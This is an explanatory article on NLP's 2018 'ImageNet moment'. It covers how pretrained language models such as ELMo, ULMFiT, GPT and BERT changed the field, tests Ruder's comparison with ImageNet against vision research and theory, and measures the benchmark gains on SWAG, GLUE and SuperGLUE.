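# The "ImageNet moment" of 2018: pretrained language models and the forecasting of AI progress

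## What happened to language AI in 2018?

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computer science concerned with programs that work on human language, such as those that translate, sort or search text or answer questions about it. In 2018 the field changed its basic method. Researchers began by training a neural network to predict words in a large body of ordinary text, and only then applied it to a particular task. Over roughly a year, four groups used this method to release systems named ELMo, ULMFiT, GPT and BERT. Each system set records on several benchmarks, the fixed public tests the field uses to rank its work.

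The change got its popular name from Sebastian Ruder's July 2018 essay *NLP's ImageNet moment has arrived*. ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs on which computer vision made a comparable leap in 2012. The episode is also useful for studying how well people forecast AI, because the test scores and much of what researchers expected beforehand are public.

### The recipe before 2018

A neural network is a large calculation arranged in layers, with adjustable numbers called parameters. Researchers train it on examples whose answers they know, adjusting the parameters to bring its output closer to those answers. The network can only calculate with numbers, so the first layer of a language system holds a list of numbers, called a word vector, for each word in its vocabulary. After 2013, most researchers stopped computing these vectors afresh for each project and used ready-made ones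 from word2vec or GloVe, two methods that derive vectors from large amounts of unlabelled text. Both methods rely on which words appear near one another, so words with similar uses get similar vectors.

In the standard recipe, as Ruder described it, pretrained word vectors filled only the first layer, and the rest of the network learned from scratch, using labelled examples of one task. On tasks with few examples, the vectors improved results by two or three percentage points. This was useful, but the network still had to learn harder things, such as how "not" changes a sentence or which noun a pronoun stands for, from the examples for that one task. Ruder compared this approach to starting a vision system with only the ability to detect edges.

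Labelled examples were scarce because people had to write the labels. In *Open Sourcing BERT*, Devlin and Chang (2018) put most task-specific datasets at a few thousand to a few hundred thousand examples, while the networks of the time kept improving with millions. They also pointed to a defect in giving each word only one vector, since "bank" then had the same vector in "bank account" and "bank of the river".

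Language researchers were already using neural networks before 2018. In his 2022 essay *Human Language Understanding & Reasoning*, the Stanford NLP researcher Christopher Manning writes that neural networks gave the field better models between 2013 and 2018, but that researchers still built a separate supervised model for each task. "Everything changed in 2018", he writes, and the change was in what the models learned from.

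### Language models, loss and perplexity

That source was the language model, a program that assigns probabilities to the next word, or to a missing one, given the surrounding text. A phone keyboard that suggests the next word contains one. Howard and Ruder (2018), in *Introducing state of the art text classification with universal language models*, used the keyboard to explain why such a simple task might teach a network a lot. The likely next word is "dog" after "I ate a hot" and "weather" after "It is very hot". To predict such words consistently, a model needs grammar and some facts about the world.

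The training needs no human labels because the text already shows which word comes next. A computer can hide that word, let the model predict it, and adjust the parameters to reduce the error. This removes the shortage of examples, since every page of a book or encyclopedia supplies hundreds. Researchers now call this method self-supervised learning, but in 2018 they mostly called it "unsupervised".

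To measure how well a language model predicts, researchers use its loss. For a text of N words,

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(word | earlier words)

where the sum runs over all the words and log is the natural logarithm. The formula takes the probability that the model gave to each word that really came next, averages the logarithms and flips the sign. Lower is better, and a model that gave every correct word a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. Perplexity is the same measure on a more readable scale:

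perplexity = exp(L)

Suppose a model predicts the sentence "The dog barked loudly" one word at a time, giving "the" a probability of 0.2, "dog" 0.01, "barked" 0.25 and "loudly" 0.2. The logarithms of these probabilities are about −1.61, −4.61, −1.39 and −1.61. They add up to −9.21, so the loss is 9.21 / 4, or 2.30, and the perplexity is exp(2.30), or 10. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely words. Half of the loss comes from "dog". A better model that gave "dog" a probability of 0.16, with the rest unchanged, would have a perplexity of 5.

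The perplexities reported for GPT and BERT are not directly comparable, because the two models did different tasks and used different texts and vocabularies. *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* (Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2018), which introduced GPT, reported a perplexity of 18.4 on a collection of books. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) reported 3.23 for its largest model. GPT predicted each word from the words before it, whereas BERT filled gaps using the text on both sides.

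### Two ways to reuse a language model

Predicting words is useful mainly for transfer learning, which means applying what a model learned on one task to another. Training on the large general task, in this case word prediction, is called pretraining. The task the model is ultimately used for, such as answering questions or telling positive reviews from negative ones, is called the downstream task.

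One way to make the transfer is to freeze the pretrained model and use it as a source of features. Researchers run a text through the model and feed the numbers its layers produce for each word into a separate network built for the downstream task. These numbers replace or supplement the old word vectors. Unlike those vectors, they change with context, so "bank" gets different numbers in different sentences.

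The alternative, fine-tuning, doesn't need a separate network. Researchers add a small output layer to the pretrained model and train all the parameters, old and new, on the labelled examples. The smaller version of BERT represents each text as a list of 768 numbers, so for a task with three possible labels, only 3 × 768 = 2,304 parameters start from scratch, compared with 110 million pretrained ones.

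In 2018 it was still an open question whether fine-tuning a pretrained model was better than using its outputs as fixed features. Devlin and colleagues tried both with the same model on the task of finding names of people, places and organisations in a text, and their best feature-based variant came within 0.3 points of fine-tuning. A laboratory can also compute features once and then run many experiments on them with little computation. Fine-tuning was simpler, since one model could serve many tasks with little change.

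### The releases

ELMo (Embeddings from Language Models) took the feature-based approach. Peters, Neumann and colleagues posted the paper, *Deep contextualized word representations* (2018), on a conference reviewing site on 27 October 2017, and a public preprint followed on 15 February 2018. They trained one language model to predict forwards through a text and another to predict backwards, then combined the inner layers of both to replace fixed word vectors. ELMo was new in giving the downstream system access to all the layers, so that it could learn its own mixture of them, which the researchers found crucial to the results. ELMo could be added to existing systems, and it improved on the best earlier results in six tasks.

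Jeremy Howard of fast.ai, a group that teaches and researches deep learning, developed ULMFiT (Universal Language Model Fine-tuning) with Ruder. Their paper, *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, first appeared on 18 January 2018, and the code and trained models followed in May. The method trains a language model on about 100 million words of Wikipedia, continues training it on unlabelled text similar to the task's, and then trains it to classify using labelled examples. Earlier attempts to fine-tune language models had needed millions of documents to work. Howard and Ruder needed far fewer because they carefully controlled how fast the model learned, so that later stages did not erase what it had learned in the first stage. They reported that on one task with two categories, 100 labelled examples and about 50,000 unlabelled ones did as well as 10,000 labelled examples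 without pretraining.

Both systems used an older kind of network, the LSTM (long short-term memory). LSTMs are recurrent networks, which process text one word at a time, and the calculation for each word needs the result for the previous word. A 512-word passage therefore takes 512 steps in a row, however many processors are available. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) had proposed a design without this limit, the transformer. Its central operation, attention, computes a new vector for each position in the text as a weighted average of the vectors at other positions, with weights that depend on how well the positions match. Within a layer, the result for one position does not depend on the results for the others, so graphics processors, which can do many multiplications at once, can process a whole passage together. Attention also links distant words directly,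 whereas a recurrent network has to carry information through every word in between.

This made it practical to train larger models on more text. The computation that attention requires grows with the square of the passage length, but at the lengths then in use, the benefits outweighed the extra computation. Vaswani and colleagues were working on translation, and they set a new record in it after as little as twelve hours of training on eight processors.

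GPT (Generative Pre-Training), which the company OpenAI released in June 2018, combined the transformer with fine-tuning. Radford and colleagues trained a twelve-layer transformer to predict the next word in more than 7,000 unpublished books. They also avoided building a special network for each task by rewriting every task as a single sequence of text. For example, when the task was to say whether one sentence followed from another, they joined the two with a marker between them. Pretraining took a month on eight graphics processors. OpenAI listed this as a drawback but noted that it only had to be done once. The company also found that the model had some ability to do certain tasks zero-shot, that is, without any training examples of them. To judge a film review, the researchers added the word "very" after a sentence from it and checked whether the model rated "positive" or "negative" as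 more likely to come next. This was right about 80% of the time, about as accurate as classic simple methods.

Google followed with BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers) on 11 October 2018. Devlin and colleagues kept GPT's general plan and deliberately made the smaller of their two models the same size as GPT, but they changed the prediction task. GPT works from left to right, so when it processes "bank" in "I accessed the bank account", it can use "I accessed the" but not "account". This is a handicap when the task is to interpret a finished sentence. Simply letting the network use both sides does not work, because in a many-layered network the word to be predicted would leak back in through its neighbours.

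BERT learned by predicting words from the text on both sides of them. In each training passage, 15% of the words or word pieces were picked at random, and the model had to recover the originals. About 80% of those picked were replaced with a blank marker, 10% were replaced with a random word, so that "my dog is hairy" might become "my dog is apple", and 10% were left unchanged. Training used this mix because the blank marker never occurs in real tasks, and a model that had learned to attend only to blanks would have been poorly prepared for ordinary text. BERT also learned to predict whether one passage followed another in the source.

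Filling gaps also has drawbacks. BERT learns from predicting only about one in seven words in a passage, while a left-to-right model learns from predicting every word, so BERT learns somewhat more slowly. Its design is also poorly suited to writing text, which left-to-right models can do naturally. The tests of 2018 mostly involved labeling or interpreting text, and on these filling gaps worked better, though by uneven margins. When Devlin and colleagues trained a left-to-right version on the same data, it scored about ten points lower than BERT on a question-answering test but only half a point lower on judging film reviews.

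| | ELMo | ULMFiT | GPT | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First public preprint or release | February 2018 | January 2018 | June 2018 | October 2018 |
| Builders | Allen Institute for AI and others | Howard (fast.ai) and Ruder | OpenAI | Google |
| Network | LSTM | LSTM | Transformer | Transformer |
| Prediction task | Next word, and separately the previous word | Next word | Next word | Hidden words, using both sides |
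| Pretraining text | About 1 billion words of shuffled sentences | About 100 million words of Wikipedia | About 800 million words of books | 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia |
| Reuse | Source of features | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning | Mainly fine-tuning |

BERT was also the largest effort of the four. Its bigger version had 340 million parameters and took four days to train on 64 of Google's own TPU chips. Devlin and Chang said those chips were the missing piece that made the method work so well. Google rents them out, so the remark was partly advertising, but it was plausible because fast hardware let the team try many variants quickly. By 2 November Google had released the code and the trained models, and anyone could fine-tune BERT in a few hours or less.

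### The phrase

Ruder's essay, dated 8 July 2018, appeared in *Perspectives*, the opinion section of the online AI magazine The Gradient, a month after GPT and three months before BERT. He claimed that pretrained language models might do for NLP what models pretrained on ImageNet had done for vision. He was writing about ELMo, ULMFiT and GPT, which he called "the OpenAI transformer" because the name GPT was not yet in general use. Ruder had a stake in this claim, since he had co-written ULMFiT, and he and Howard had already drawn the parallel with ImageNet when they released their code in May.

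The phrase quickly reached general readers. A 2018 press article, which NewsLab reposted, reported a potential breakthrough at fast.ai, OpenAI and the Allen Institute for AI, and quoted Ruder's name for it. BERT, which became the best known of the four systems, was not part of Ruder's original argument. He announced the moment based on three models, two of them built on the older LSTM, but wrote only that they "may have" the same impact as ImageNet.

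## What did the comparison with ImageNet claim, and does it hold?

ImageNet changed computer vision twice, so "ImageNet moment" can mean two things. In 2012, a neural network won the yearly ImageNet contest by such a margin that most competitors switched to the same method. From 2013, researchers found that they could reuse the features a network learned from ImageNet for other vision tasks. Ruder mentioned both events in The Gradient, but his argument about language depends on the second.

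### The contest of 2012

ImageNet holds more than 14 million photographs, which online workers sorted by hand into over 20,000 categories. A yearly contest that began in 2010 used about 1.2 million of them, in 1,000 categories. Entrants could guess five categories for each test photograph, and their top-5 error was the share of photographs for which all five guesses were wrong.

The 2010 and 2011 winners used hand-designed visual features and had errors of 28.2% and 25.8%. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a deep neural network with 60 million parameters, now known as AlexNet. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers' paper, reports that its error was 16.4% when the team trained only on the contest's images and 15.3% when it added other images from ImageNet. The runner-up, a Tokyo team, had an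 error of 26.2%, slightly worse than the 2011 winner.

Ruder wrote that the Toronto network did 41% better than its nearest competitor. This much-quoted figure is the relative fall in error:

(26.2 − 15.3) / 26.2 = 0.416

The 41% figure is for the entry trained with extra images. With the contest's images alone, the error rate was (26.2 − 16.4) / 26.2, or 37.4%, lower than the runner-up's. Both figures measure the reduction in errors. The entry with extra images got 84.7% of photographs right, against 73.8% for the runner-up, which is only about 15% more.

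The next year, in 2013, the contest drew 24 teams, more than in its first three years combined, and the vast majority used deep networks. The winner's error rate then fell to 6.7% in 2014 and 3.57% in 2015, according to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), which puts a trained person's error rate at about 5%. The winner's rate reached 2.25% in 2017, and the organisers retired the classification contest.

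The comparison is weak as a claim about a sudden win in a contest, because no single event in 2018 matched the 2012 ImageNet result. The language results came from several groups over about a year, on many tests, with no common runner-up. Ruder himself put ELMo's improvements at 10–20% in many cases, which is at most about half of the 2012 figure.

### Reusing what ImageNet taught

In *DeCAF*, Donahue, Jia and colleagues (2013) tested whether a network trained for the ImageNet contest was useful outside it. They trained their own copy of AlexNet on the 2012 images and froze it. They then ran new photographs through the network, recorded the numbers in one of its last hidden layers, and gave these to a linear classifier, a simple program that learns only how much weight to put on each number. ELMo later used this feature-based method for text.

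On Caltech-101, a collection of pictures of everyday objects, the method got 86.9% right with 30 training images per category. The best earlier system, which combined five kinds of hand-designed features, got 84.3%. On SUN-397, a collection of pictures of scenes such as abbeys and diners, the method got 40.9% right and the best earlier system 38.0%, although the method's network had been trained to recognize objects, not scenes.

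The clearest comparison was in identifying bird species. Donahue and colleagues took an existing method that first locates a bird's parts and replaced its hand-designed features with the network's. Accuracy rose from 51.0% to 65.0%, while the best earlier result was 56.8%. Training on ImageNet was essential to these gains. When the same network was filled with random numbers instead, its features did only about as well as traditional ones.

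Ruder cited this work as evidence that fine-tuning can give good performance with one example per category, which overstates its results. Donahue and colleagues did no fine-tuning, and their accuracy on Caltech-101 with one example per category was 33.0%, far above the roughly 1% expected from guessing but far below the result with thirty examples.

*Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition* (2014) recounts how fine-tuning came into vision at about the same time through another system, R-CNN. Ross Girshick and colleagues wanted to detect objects, which means locating them as well as naming them, but they had little labelled detection data. They trained a network to classify ImageNet photographs, then continued training it on PASCAL, a small detection dataset. Vision researchers therefore had both ways of reusing a network by 2014, four years before language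 researchers were choosing between ELMo's method and the one used by ULMFiT and GPT.

In comparing word vectors with edge detectors, Ruder assumes that the later layers of a network are also worth transferring. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) had tested this layer by layer in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* They split the 1,000 ImageNet categories at random into two halves of about 645,000 images each and trained an eight-layer network on one half. They copied its first one to seven layers into a new network, froze them, and trained the remaining layers on the other half. For comparison, they did the same with layers copied from a network trained on the same half as the new one.

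The first two layers transferred almost perfectly. The comparison networks made it possible to separate two reasons why accuracy fell after that. In the middle of the network, neighbouring layers had come to depend on each other during training, and retraining only the upper ones could not restore the fit. Near the top, the features had become specific to the original categories. The loss was also larger when the two tasks were less similar. With seven layers copied and frozen, accuracy dropped by 8% when the halves were random and by 25% when one held man-made things and the other natural ones.

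Fine-tuning turned the loss into a small gain. When the copied layers could keep learning, the new network did better than one trained only on its own half, by 1.6% on average and by 2.1% when at least five layers were copied. Comparison networks trained for just as long gained much less, so longer training does not explain the result. It surprised the researchers because the target dataset was large, and they had expected transfer to matter mainly for small ones.

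These experiments left open which properties of ImageNet made it so useful. In *What makes ImageNet good for transfer learning?* (2016), Huh, Agrawal and Efros trained AlexNet on reduced versions of the dataset and fine-tuned each network on other tasks. The table gives each network's score for detecting objects in PASCAL. The measure is mean average precision, which is out of 100 and rewards finding the right objects in the right places.

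| Pretraining data | Detection score |
|---|---|
| All 1,000 categories, 1,000 images each | 58.3 |
| All categories, 500 images each | 57.0 |
| All categories, 250 images each | 54.6 |
| 127 broad categories | 55.5 |
| None (random start, from another group's work) | 41.3 |

Pretraining on ImageNet raised performance by about 17 points, and pretraining on a quarter of the images raised it by 13. Merging the fine categories, such as breeds of dog, into 127 broad ones reduced the gain by less than three points. Leaving out every category that also occurs in PASCAL made almost no difference. ImageNet's usefulness therefore seems not to have depended closely on its size or its list of categories. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* lists other studies that reached conflicting conclusions on whether more categories or more images per category help more.

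### Ruder's search for an "ImageNet for language"

Ruder admitted that these studies only partly explained why ImageNet worked. From them he concluded that an equivalent dataset for language should be large, with something like millions of examples, and representative of the problems the field works on.

The first requirement is less strict than it sounds, since Huh and colleagues got most of the benefit from 250,000 images. The second matters more, but Ruder gave no way to measure how representative a task is, so he had to argue for his choice by comparing candidates.

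| Candidate task | What a system has to do | Data Ruder listed |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | Answer a question by marking words in a passage | Over 100,000 questions with answers |
| Natural language inference | Say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither | 570,000 sentence pairs |
| Translation | Turn text in one language into another | 40 million English–French sentence pairs |
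| Parsing | Work out the grammatical structure of a sentence | Millions of sentences with imperfect labels |
| Language modelling | Predict the next word | Up to 1 billion words in existing benchmarks, with no upper limit |

Ruder said all of these had enough data or could easily get it, though the datasets for the first two were below his own threshold. He worried more about quality, because people who write examples leave accidental clues that a system can exploit without understanding the text. That counted against reading comprehension and inference in particular.

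Ruder argued for language modelling as he and Howard had with the phone keyboard example, saying that predicting words well takes grammar and some knowledge of the world. To complete his new example, "The service was poor, but the food was", a model must also have learned that "but" introduces a contrast with "poor". He cited experiments in which language models had captured sentiment and relations between distant words, and had done better on grammatical tasks than related methods that also learned from unlabelled text.

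The other attraction was the supply of unlabelled text, in other languages as well as English. Ruder counted over 4,500 languages with more than 1,000 speakers each, most of which had hardly any labelled data. Where even unlabelled text was scarce, he suggested training one model on several related languages.

Ruder acknowledged that his argument up to this point was purely conceptual. The evidence was that ELMo, ULMFiT and GPT worked. He also conceded that predicting words is only a proxy for understanding and that some common-sense knowledge seldom appears in text, and he doubted that a single model could serve tasks such as following the characters through a story.

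Ruder ended with a theoretical argument for why transfer should work, drawn from research on multi-task learning by Rich Caruana and Jonathan Baxter in the 1990s and 2000. A learner that trains on many tasks from the same family can look for a way of representing the data that suits all of them. It then has much less to learn when a new task from that family arrives. Ruder proposed that ImageNet training is a thousand small tasks, one for each category, such as deciding whether an image shows a tabby cat. Similarly, a language model learns one task for every word in its vocabulary, by deciding whether that word comes next. With tens of thousands of words, it should end up with a representation that suits new tasks too.

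### What later theory made of the argument

Ruder's last step has a gap, because Baxter's theory is about many separate tasks and a language model has one task with many possible answers. *Blessing of Class Diversity in Pre-training* (Zhao, Chen and Du, 2022) pointed out that the theory of multi-task learning cannot explain pretraining in language, because the theory requires more tasks than there are numbers in the model's representation of a text. That representation typically has 768 numbers or more, while language models have one or two pretraining tasks.

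They then proved a version of the result in which the possible answers take the place of the tasks. A model like BERT chooses among about 30,000 words and word pieces, far more than 768. Each has its own list of weights in the network's last layer, and the proof requires these lists to be diverse, pointing in enough different directions to cover the whole representation. If many words had nearly the same weights, the model would learn little from predicting them, and the guarantee would become weak.

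The simplest case in the paper shows where the saving comes from. Let d be the number of values that describe an input, r the smaller number in the learned representation, n the number of pretraining examples and m the number of labelled examples for the downstream task. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and assuming that the words are diverse, the limits on the extra error compared with the best possible predictor are:

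with pretraining: √(d r² / n) + √(r / m)

without pretraining: √(d / m)

If d = 10,000, r = 100, m = 10,000 and n = 10 billion, the limit is √1 = 1 without pretraining and 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 with it. The pretrained model needs labelled examples only to learn the final step, which involves 100 values instead of 10,000. It learns the rest from unlabelled text. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show why a small labelled dataset can be enough.

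The result supports Ruder's intuition that a large vocabulary can substitute for many tasks. It doesn't show that language modelling is representative, which is Ruder's second requirement, because Zhao and colleagues assume a mathematical version of that requirement. In their setting, the same representation is ideal for predicting words and for the downstream task.

Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020), in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, had come closer to explaining why the two tasks are related. They observed that many classification tasks are sentence completions in disguise, as in OpenAI's film-review test of GPT. One can add "This movie is" to a review and ask whether words like "good" or words like "boring" are more likely to follow. In symbols, the classifier computes

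score = Σ v(w) p(w | review)

where p is the probability that word w comes next, and v(w) is a weight, positive for favourable words and negative for unfavourable ones. The review counts as positive if the score is above zero. Saunshi and colleagues call a task "natural" if a classifier of this kind, given the true probabilities, solves it with only a small loss τ.

No real model has the true probabilities. They proved that if a model's loss in predicting words is within ε of the lowest possible, its loss on a natural task is at most

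τ + C√ε

where C depends on the task. When ε falls to a quarter, the second term halves. This gives a reason for something researchers had noticed in practice, that models with lower perplexity tend to do better on downstream tasks. The team also checked the idea on real data, and found that the probabilities of a small set of words were enough to classify film reviews and news articles fairly well.

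Ruder argued that predicting thousands of words prepares a model for tasks it wasn't trained on. Saunshi and colleagues argued instead that the downstream task is already part of predicting words, because people do write "this movie is boring" after complaining about a film. Their proof covers only text classification with a simple classifier on top of a fixed model, and they did not address why some network designs learn better than others.

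*The Coverage Principle* (2025) studies coverage, roughly the probability that a model assigns to good answers, which further training can then build on. It proves that training a model to predict the next word improves coverage as a side effect, and that coverage can improve faster than the loss. But a model's coverage comes from its training text, so Ruder's requirement of a representative dataset still applies.

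### Where the analogy fails

The most obvious difference is that people had to label ImageNet. Language modelling needs no labels, so its closest counterpart in vision was the attempt to learn from unlabelled images rather than ImageNet training. Such methods trained a model to predict, for example, a photograph's colours or the sound that went with a scene. In 2016 Huh and colleagues reported that none of these methods had yet beaten training on ImageNet's labels. By 2018 language researchers had gone further in learning without labels than vision researchers had.

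ImageNet also provided both the data for pretraining and the contest that measured progress. In language, these were separate. GPT was pretrained on books, but nobody ranked systems by how well they predicted those books. The benchmarks that people watched supplied data only for fine-tuning. When a language benchmark became too easy, researchers could replace it and keep pretraining on the same text.

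A more serious challenge to the comparison came from computer vision research. Ruder had written that vision researchers now considered it foolhardy not to pretrain on ImageNet. Four months later, *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* (He, Girshick and Dollár, 2018) showed that this pretraining was often unnecessary for an important task. Girshick had developed R-CNN, which helped make pretraining standard.

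The researchers trained the same object detector twice on COCO, a dataset with 118,000 training images, starting once from ImageNet pretraining and once from random numbers. They changed the usual procedure only by training for longer and by using a method that kept the numbers inside the network in a workable range. After 180,000 training steps, the pretrained detector led by 40.3 to 36.8 in average precision. After 540,000 steps, the detector trained from scratch had caught up. Earlier researchers had usually stopped training too soon to see this.

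He and colleagues then repeated the experiment with less data:

| COCO training images | Trained from scratch | Pretrained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 118,000 | 41.3 | 41.1 |
| 35,000 | 36.3 | 36.3 |
| 10,000 | 25.9 | 26.0 |
| 3,500 | 9.3 | 16.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.5 | 9.9 |

Training from scratch stopped working when the training set shrank to somewhere between 10,000 and 3,500 images. The detector still learned the training images but did badly on new ones. On PASCAL, pretraining also kept its lead, by 82.7 to 77.6, even with 15,000 images. The reason, He and colleagues suspected, was that each PASCAL image has only two or three labelled objects, while a COCO image has about seven. They concluded that ImageNet pretraining mainly saves time and improves the final result only when labelled data are scarce. They called it a "historical workaround" but expected it to last for some time.

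This also fits the older results, since the 17-point gain from pretraining that Huh and colleagues found was on PASCAL, a small dataset. Ruder's analogy still holds if it is narrowed to the claim that pretraining makes up for a shortage of labelled examples. Such shortages were usual in language tasks, and ULMFiT did well with very few labelled examples. The exception was translation, where the transformer set its record in 2017 by training on tens of millions of sentence pairs, without pretraining.

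Two of the reasons that He and colleagues gave for doubting the value of ImageNet pretraining apply much less to text. First, they argued that the effort of labelling ImageNet might be better spent on labelling data for the target task, but pretraining on text requires no labelling. Second, they noted that pretraining on up to 3,000 times as many images as ImageNet had improved detection on COCO by only about 1.5 points.

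The other reason was a mismatch between tasks. ImageNet training teaches a network what is in a picture but little about where it is, and pretraining helped least on tasks that required exact positions. Word prediction has a smaller mismatch with most language tasks, since both the questions and the answers are text. The comparison with ImageNet therefore overstated the 2018 results as a contest victory, but it probably understated the value of language modelling as a source of reusable features.

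### The phrase as a prediction

Ruder also predicted in his essay that in a year's time practitioners would have replaced pretrained word vectors with pretrained language models. The prediction came true, but the phrase "ImageNet moment" spread before anyone could know that it would. On 29 August 2018, seven weeks after the essay, the phrase appeared in *Breakthroughs in transfer learning for natural language processing*, a Cloudera Fast Forward Labs newsletter for companies that use machine learning. Its writers complained about hype in their field but saw no reason why transfer learning should not do for language what it had done for vision.

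People have since announced or predicted similar moments in other areas of AI, often comparing them to successes more recent than ImageNet. In October 2023 Google DeepMind said that a shared dataset from many kinds of robot could advance robotics as ImageNet had advanced computer vision. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said in January 2025 that the "ChatGPT moment" for general robotics was just around the corner, and in January 2026 that it had arrived. In July 2025 the founders of Mechanize, a company that makes training environments for AI, predicted a "GPT-3 moment" for reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trial and error from rewards. They expected training across thousands of varied environments to produce models that quickly pick up new tasks.

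Ruder's claim is the only one of these that can be judged correct without much argument, because he said what practitioners would do and by when. Huang gave no test in either of his statements for whether the moment had come. Mechanize forecast a result that one could look for, but didn't specify how quick and how general the learning would have to be. Ruder, Huang and Mechanize all had an interest in being believed. Huang's company, Nvidia, sells the chips that robot makers would need.

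The famous claims of an "ImageNet moment" are a poor guide to how often such claims are right, because people repeat the ones that came true and few go back to check the ones that failed. Suppose that researchers announce 20 "ImageNet moments" and four prove real. If people later remember three of the four successes but only two of the 16 failures, three of the five claims they remember were right. Such claims would then seem to be right 60% of the time, when the true rate is 20%.

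The candidates for an "ImageNet for language" show how failed announcements of this kind can be forgotten. In the months before Ruder wrote, other groups had pretrained models on translation, inference, parsing and predicting the emoji in a message. Any of them could have announced an ImageNet moment for language. To find out how often such announcements are right, someone would have to record them as they are made, each with a date and a test, and score them all later.

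## How large and how fast was the jump in test scores?

The size of the jump depended heavily on the test. In October 2018, Devlin and colleagues reported record scores for BERT on eleven tasks. Its lead over earlier systems ranged from 0.2 points, on finding names in a text, to 27 points, on a set of multiple-choice questions called SWAG.

### SWAG: 59% to 86% in two months

SWAG (Situations With Adversarial Generations) tests common sense about everyday scenes. Each of its 113,000 questions describes a moment in a video and offers four possible continuations. One question begins, "On stage, a woman takes a seat at the piano." The right continuation is that she nervously puts her fingers on the keys. In one of the wrong continuations, she sits on a bench while her sister plays with a doll.

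Most of the right answers are real video captions. In *SWAG*, Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) produced the wrong ones with a procedure they called adversarial filtering. An LSTM language model first wrote 1,023 candidate endings for each question. The researchers then trained simple classifiers on part of the data to tell real endings from machine-written ones, and tested them on the rest. They replaced wrong endings that the classifiers easily recognised with ones the classifiers were more likely to mistake for real. After many rounds, each with a new split of the data, the classifiers did little better than guessing. Paid workers then checked the endings and threw out gibberish.

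These classifiers used only stylistic features, such as an ending's length, its vocabulary and how predictable its words were. The filter therefore removed the clues that simple programs could use, but Zellers and colleagues warned that subtler ones probably remained. Of the stronger systems they then tested on the finished questions, the best was an existing network for natural language inference with ELMo's features as input. It answered 59.2% correctly, compared with 52.7% for the same network with ordinary GloVe vectors and 25% for guessing.

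That was in August 2018. In October, the larger version of BERT got 86.3%. Five workers who answered 100 of the questions and settled disagreements by majority vote had got 88%, so BERT closed

(86.3 − 59.2) / (88.0 − 59.2) = 0.94

or 94% of the gap between the best earlier system and people. The human figure is rough, since a sample of 100 questions has a margin of error of about six points. A single worker got 82.8%, and the paper's first author, acting as the expert, got 85%. BERT beat both.

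The two-month interval makes progress look faster than it was. In the final version of their paper, Devlin and colleagues also listed GPT's SWAG score of 78.0%. OpenAI had released GPT in June, two months before SWAG appeared, but Zellers and colleagues had not included it in their comparison. Their 59% was therefore out of date when they published it, and about 19 of the 27 points came from a model older than the test. Some of the same researchers later built a harder successor, HellaSwag, with stronger models as the filter.

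### GLUE: past the human score in 14 months

*GLUE*, or General Language Understanding Evaluation (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), combined nine tasks into one benchmark in April 2018. Systems must judge, for example, whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a film review is positive, whether two questions mean the same and whether one sentence follows from another. The organisers keep most of the answers private and score entries on their own server. If a task has two measures, they average those first, then average the nine task scores with equal weight.

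| Date | System | GLUE score |
|---|---|---|
| Before June 2018 | Best earlier system | 68.9 |
| June 2018 | GPT | 72.8 |
| October 2018 | BERT, larger version | 80.4 |
| April 2019 | MT-DNN (Microsoft, built on BERT) | 83.7 |
| 24 May 2019 | MT-DNN | 83.9 |
| Early July 2019 | XLNet | 88.4 |
| | Human estimate | 87.1 |

The table's starting score of 68.9 is not certain. OpenAI gave that figure when it released GPT, but later accounts give 70.0. The first version of the GLUE paper listed only 60.3 for its best system, apparently because of an arithmetic error. That system's nine task scores add up to 603, which was divided by ten instead of nine. The correct average is 67.0, so measuring the jump from 60.3 would overstate it by more than six points.

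GLUE had no human score until February 2019, according to Quanta Magazine's *Machines Beat Humans on a Reading Test. But Do They Understand?* To obtain one, Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, gave paid workers short instructions and 20 practice examples per task, then took the majority vote of five workers on up to 500 test questions. The human score was 87.1. GPT had closed 21% of the gap between 68.9 and that score, and BERT brought the total to 63%.

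Nangia and Bowman called their estimate of human performance conservative, with good reason. Their workers did worse than BERT, which had trained on 364,000 examples, at deciding whether two Quora questions mean the same thing. The researchers themselves found it hard to write short instructions that matched the dataset's labels. On the questions where all five workers agreed, people scored 93.7 and BERT 83.5, a wider gap than on the full set.

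According to *Natural Language Processing Models Get Literate*, a review of 2019 from DeepLearning.AI, MT-DNN passed the human score in June 2019. Much of that final gain came from one task, WNLI, which has fewer than 150 test questions about what a pronoun refers to, adapted from puzzles called Winograd schemas. Until spring 2019, no system had beaten the 65.1% scored by always choosing the more common answer. People scored 95.9%. Averaged over nine tasks, that 30.8-point difference accounted for 3.4 of the 6.6 points by which BERT trailed people overall.

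Then several groups found a way to generate extra training examples for these puzzles, and the best score rose to 90.4%. That gain alone added (90.4 − 65.1) / 9, or 2.8 points, to the GLUE score. Adding this to the late-May score of 83.9 gives 86.7, almost the human score. The rest of the rise came from general improvement in language models.

### SuperGLUE and SQuAD 2.0

Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) had a replacement for GLUE, *SuperGLUE*, ready by May 2019. They kept GLUE's two hardest tasks and chose six more from about 30 proposals, after running BERT on the candidates and discarding those that were too easy for it. BERT scored 69.0, or 71.5 with extra training on related datasets, which left it about 18 points below the human score of 89.8. The gap was partly due to how the researchers selected tasks, since they were looking for ones on which BERT did badly.

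The gap between models and humans closed more slowly on SuperGLUE than on GLUE, but most of it closed early. RoBERTa, a version of BERT trained longer and on more text, appeared in August 2019 and scored 84.6, closing 72% of the gap between 71.5 and the human score. Google's T5 later reached 89.3.

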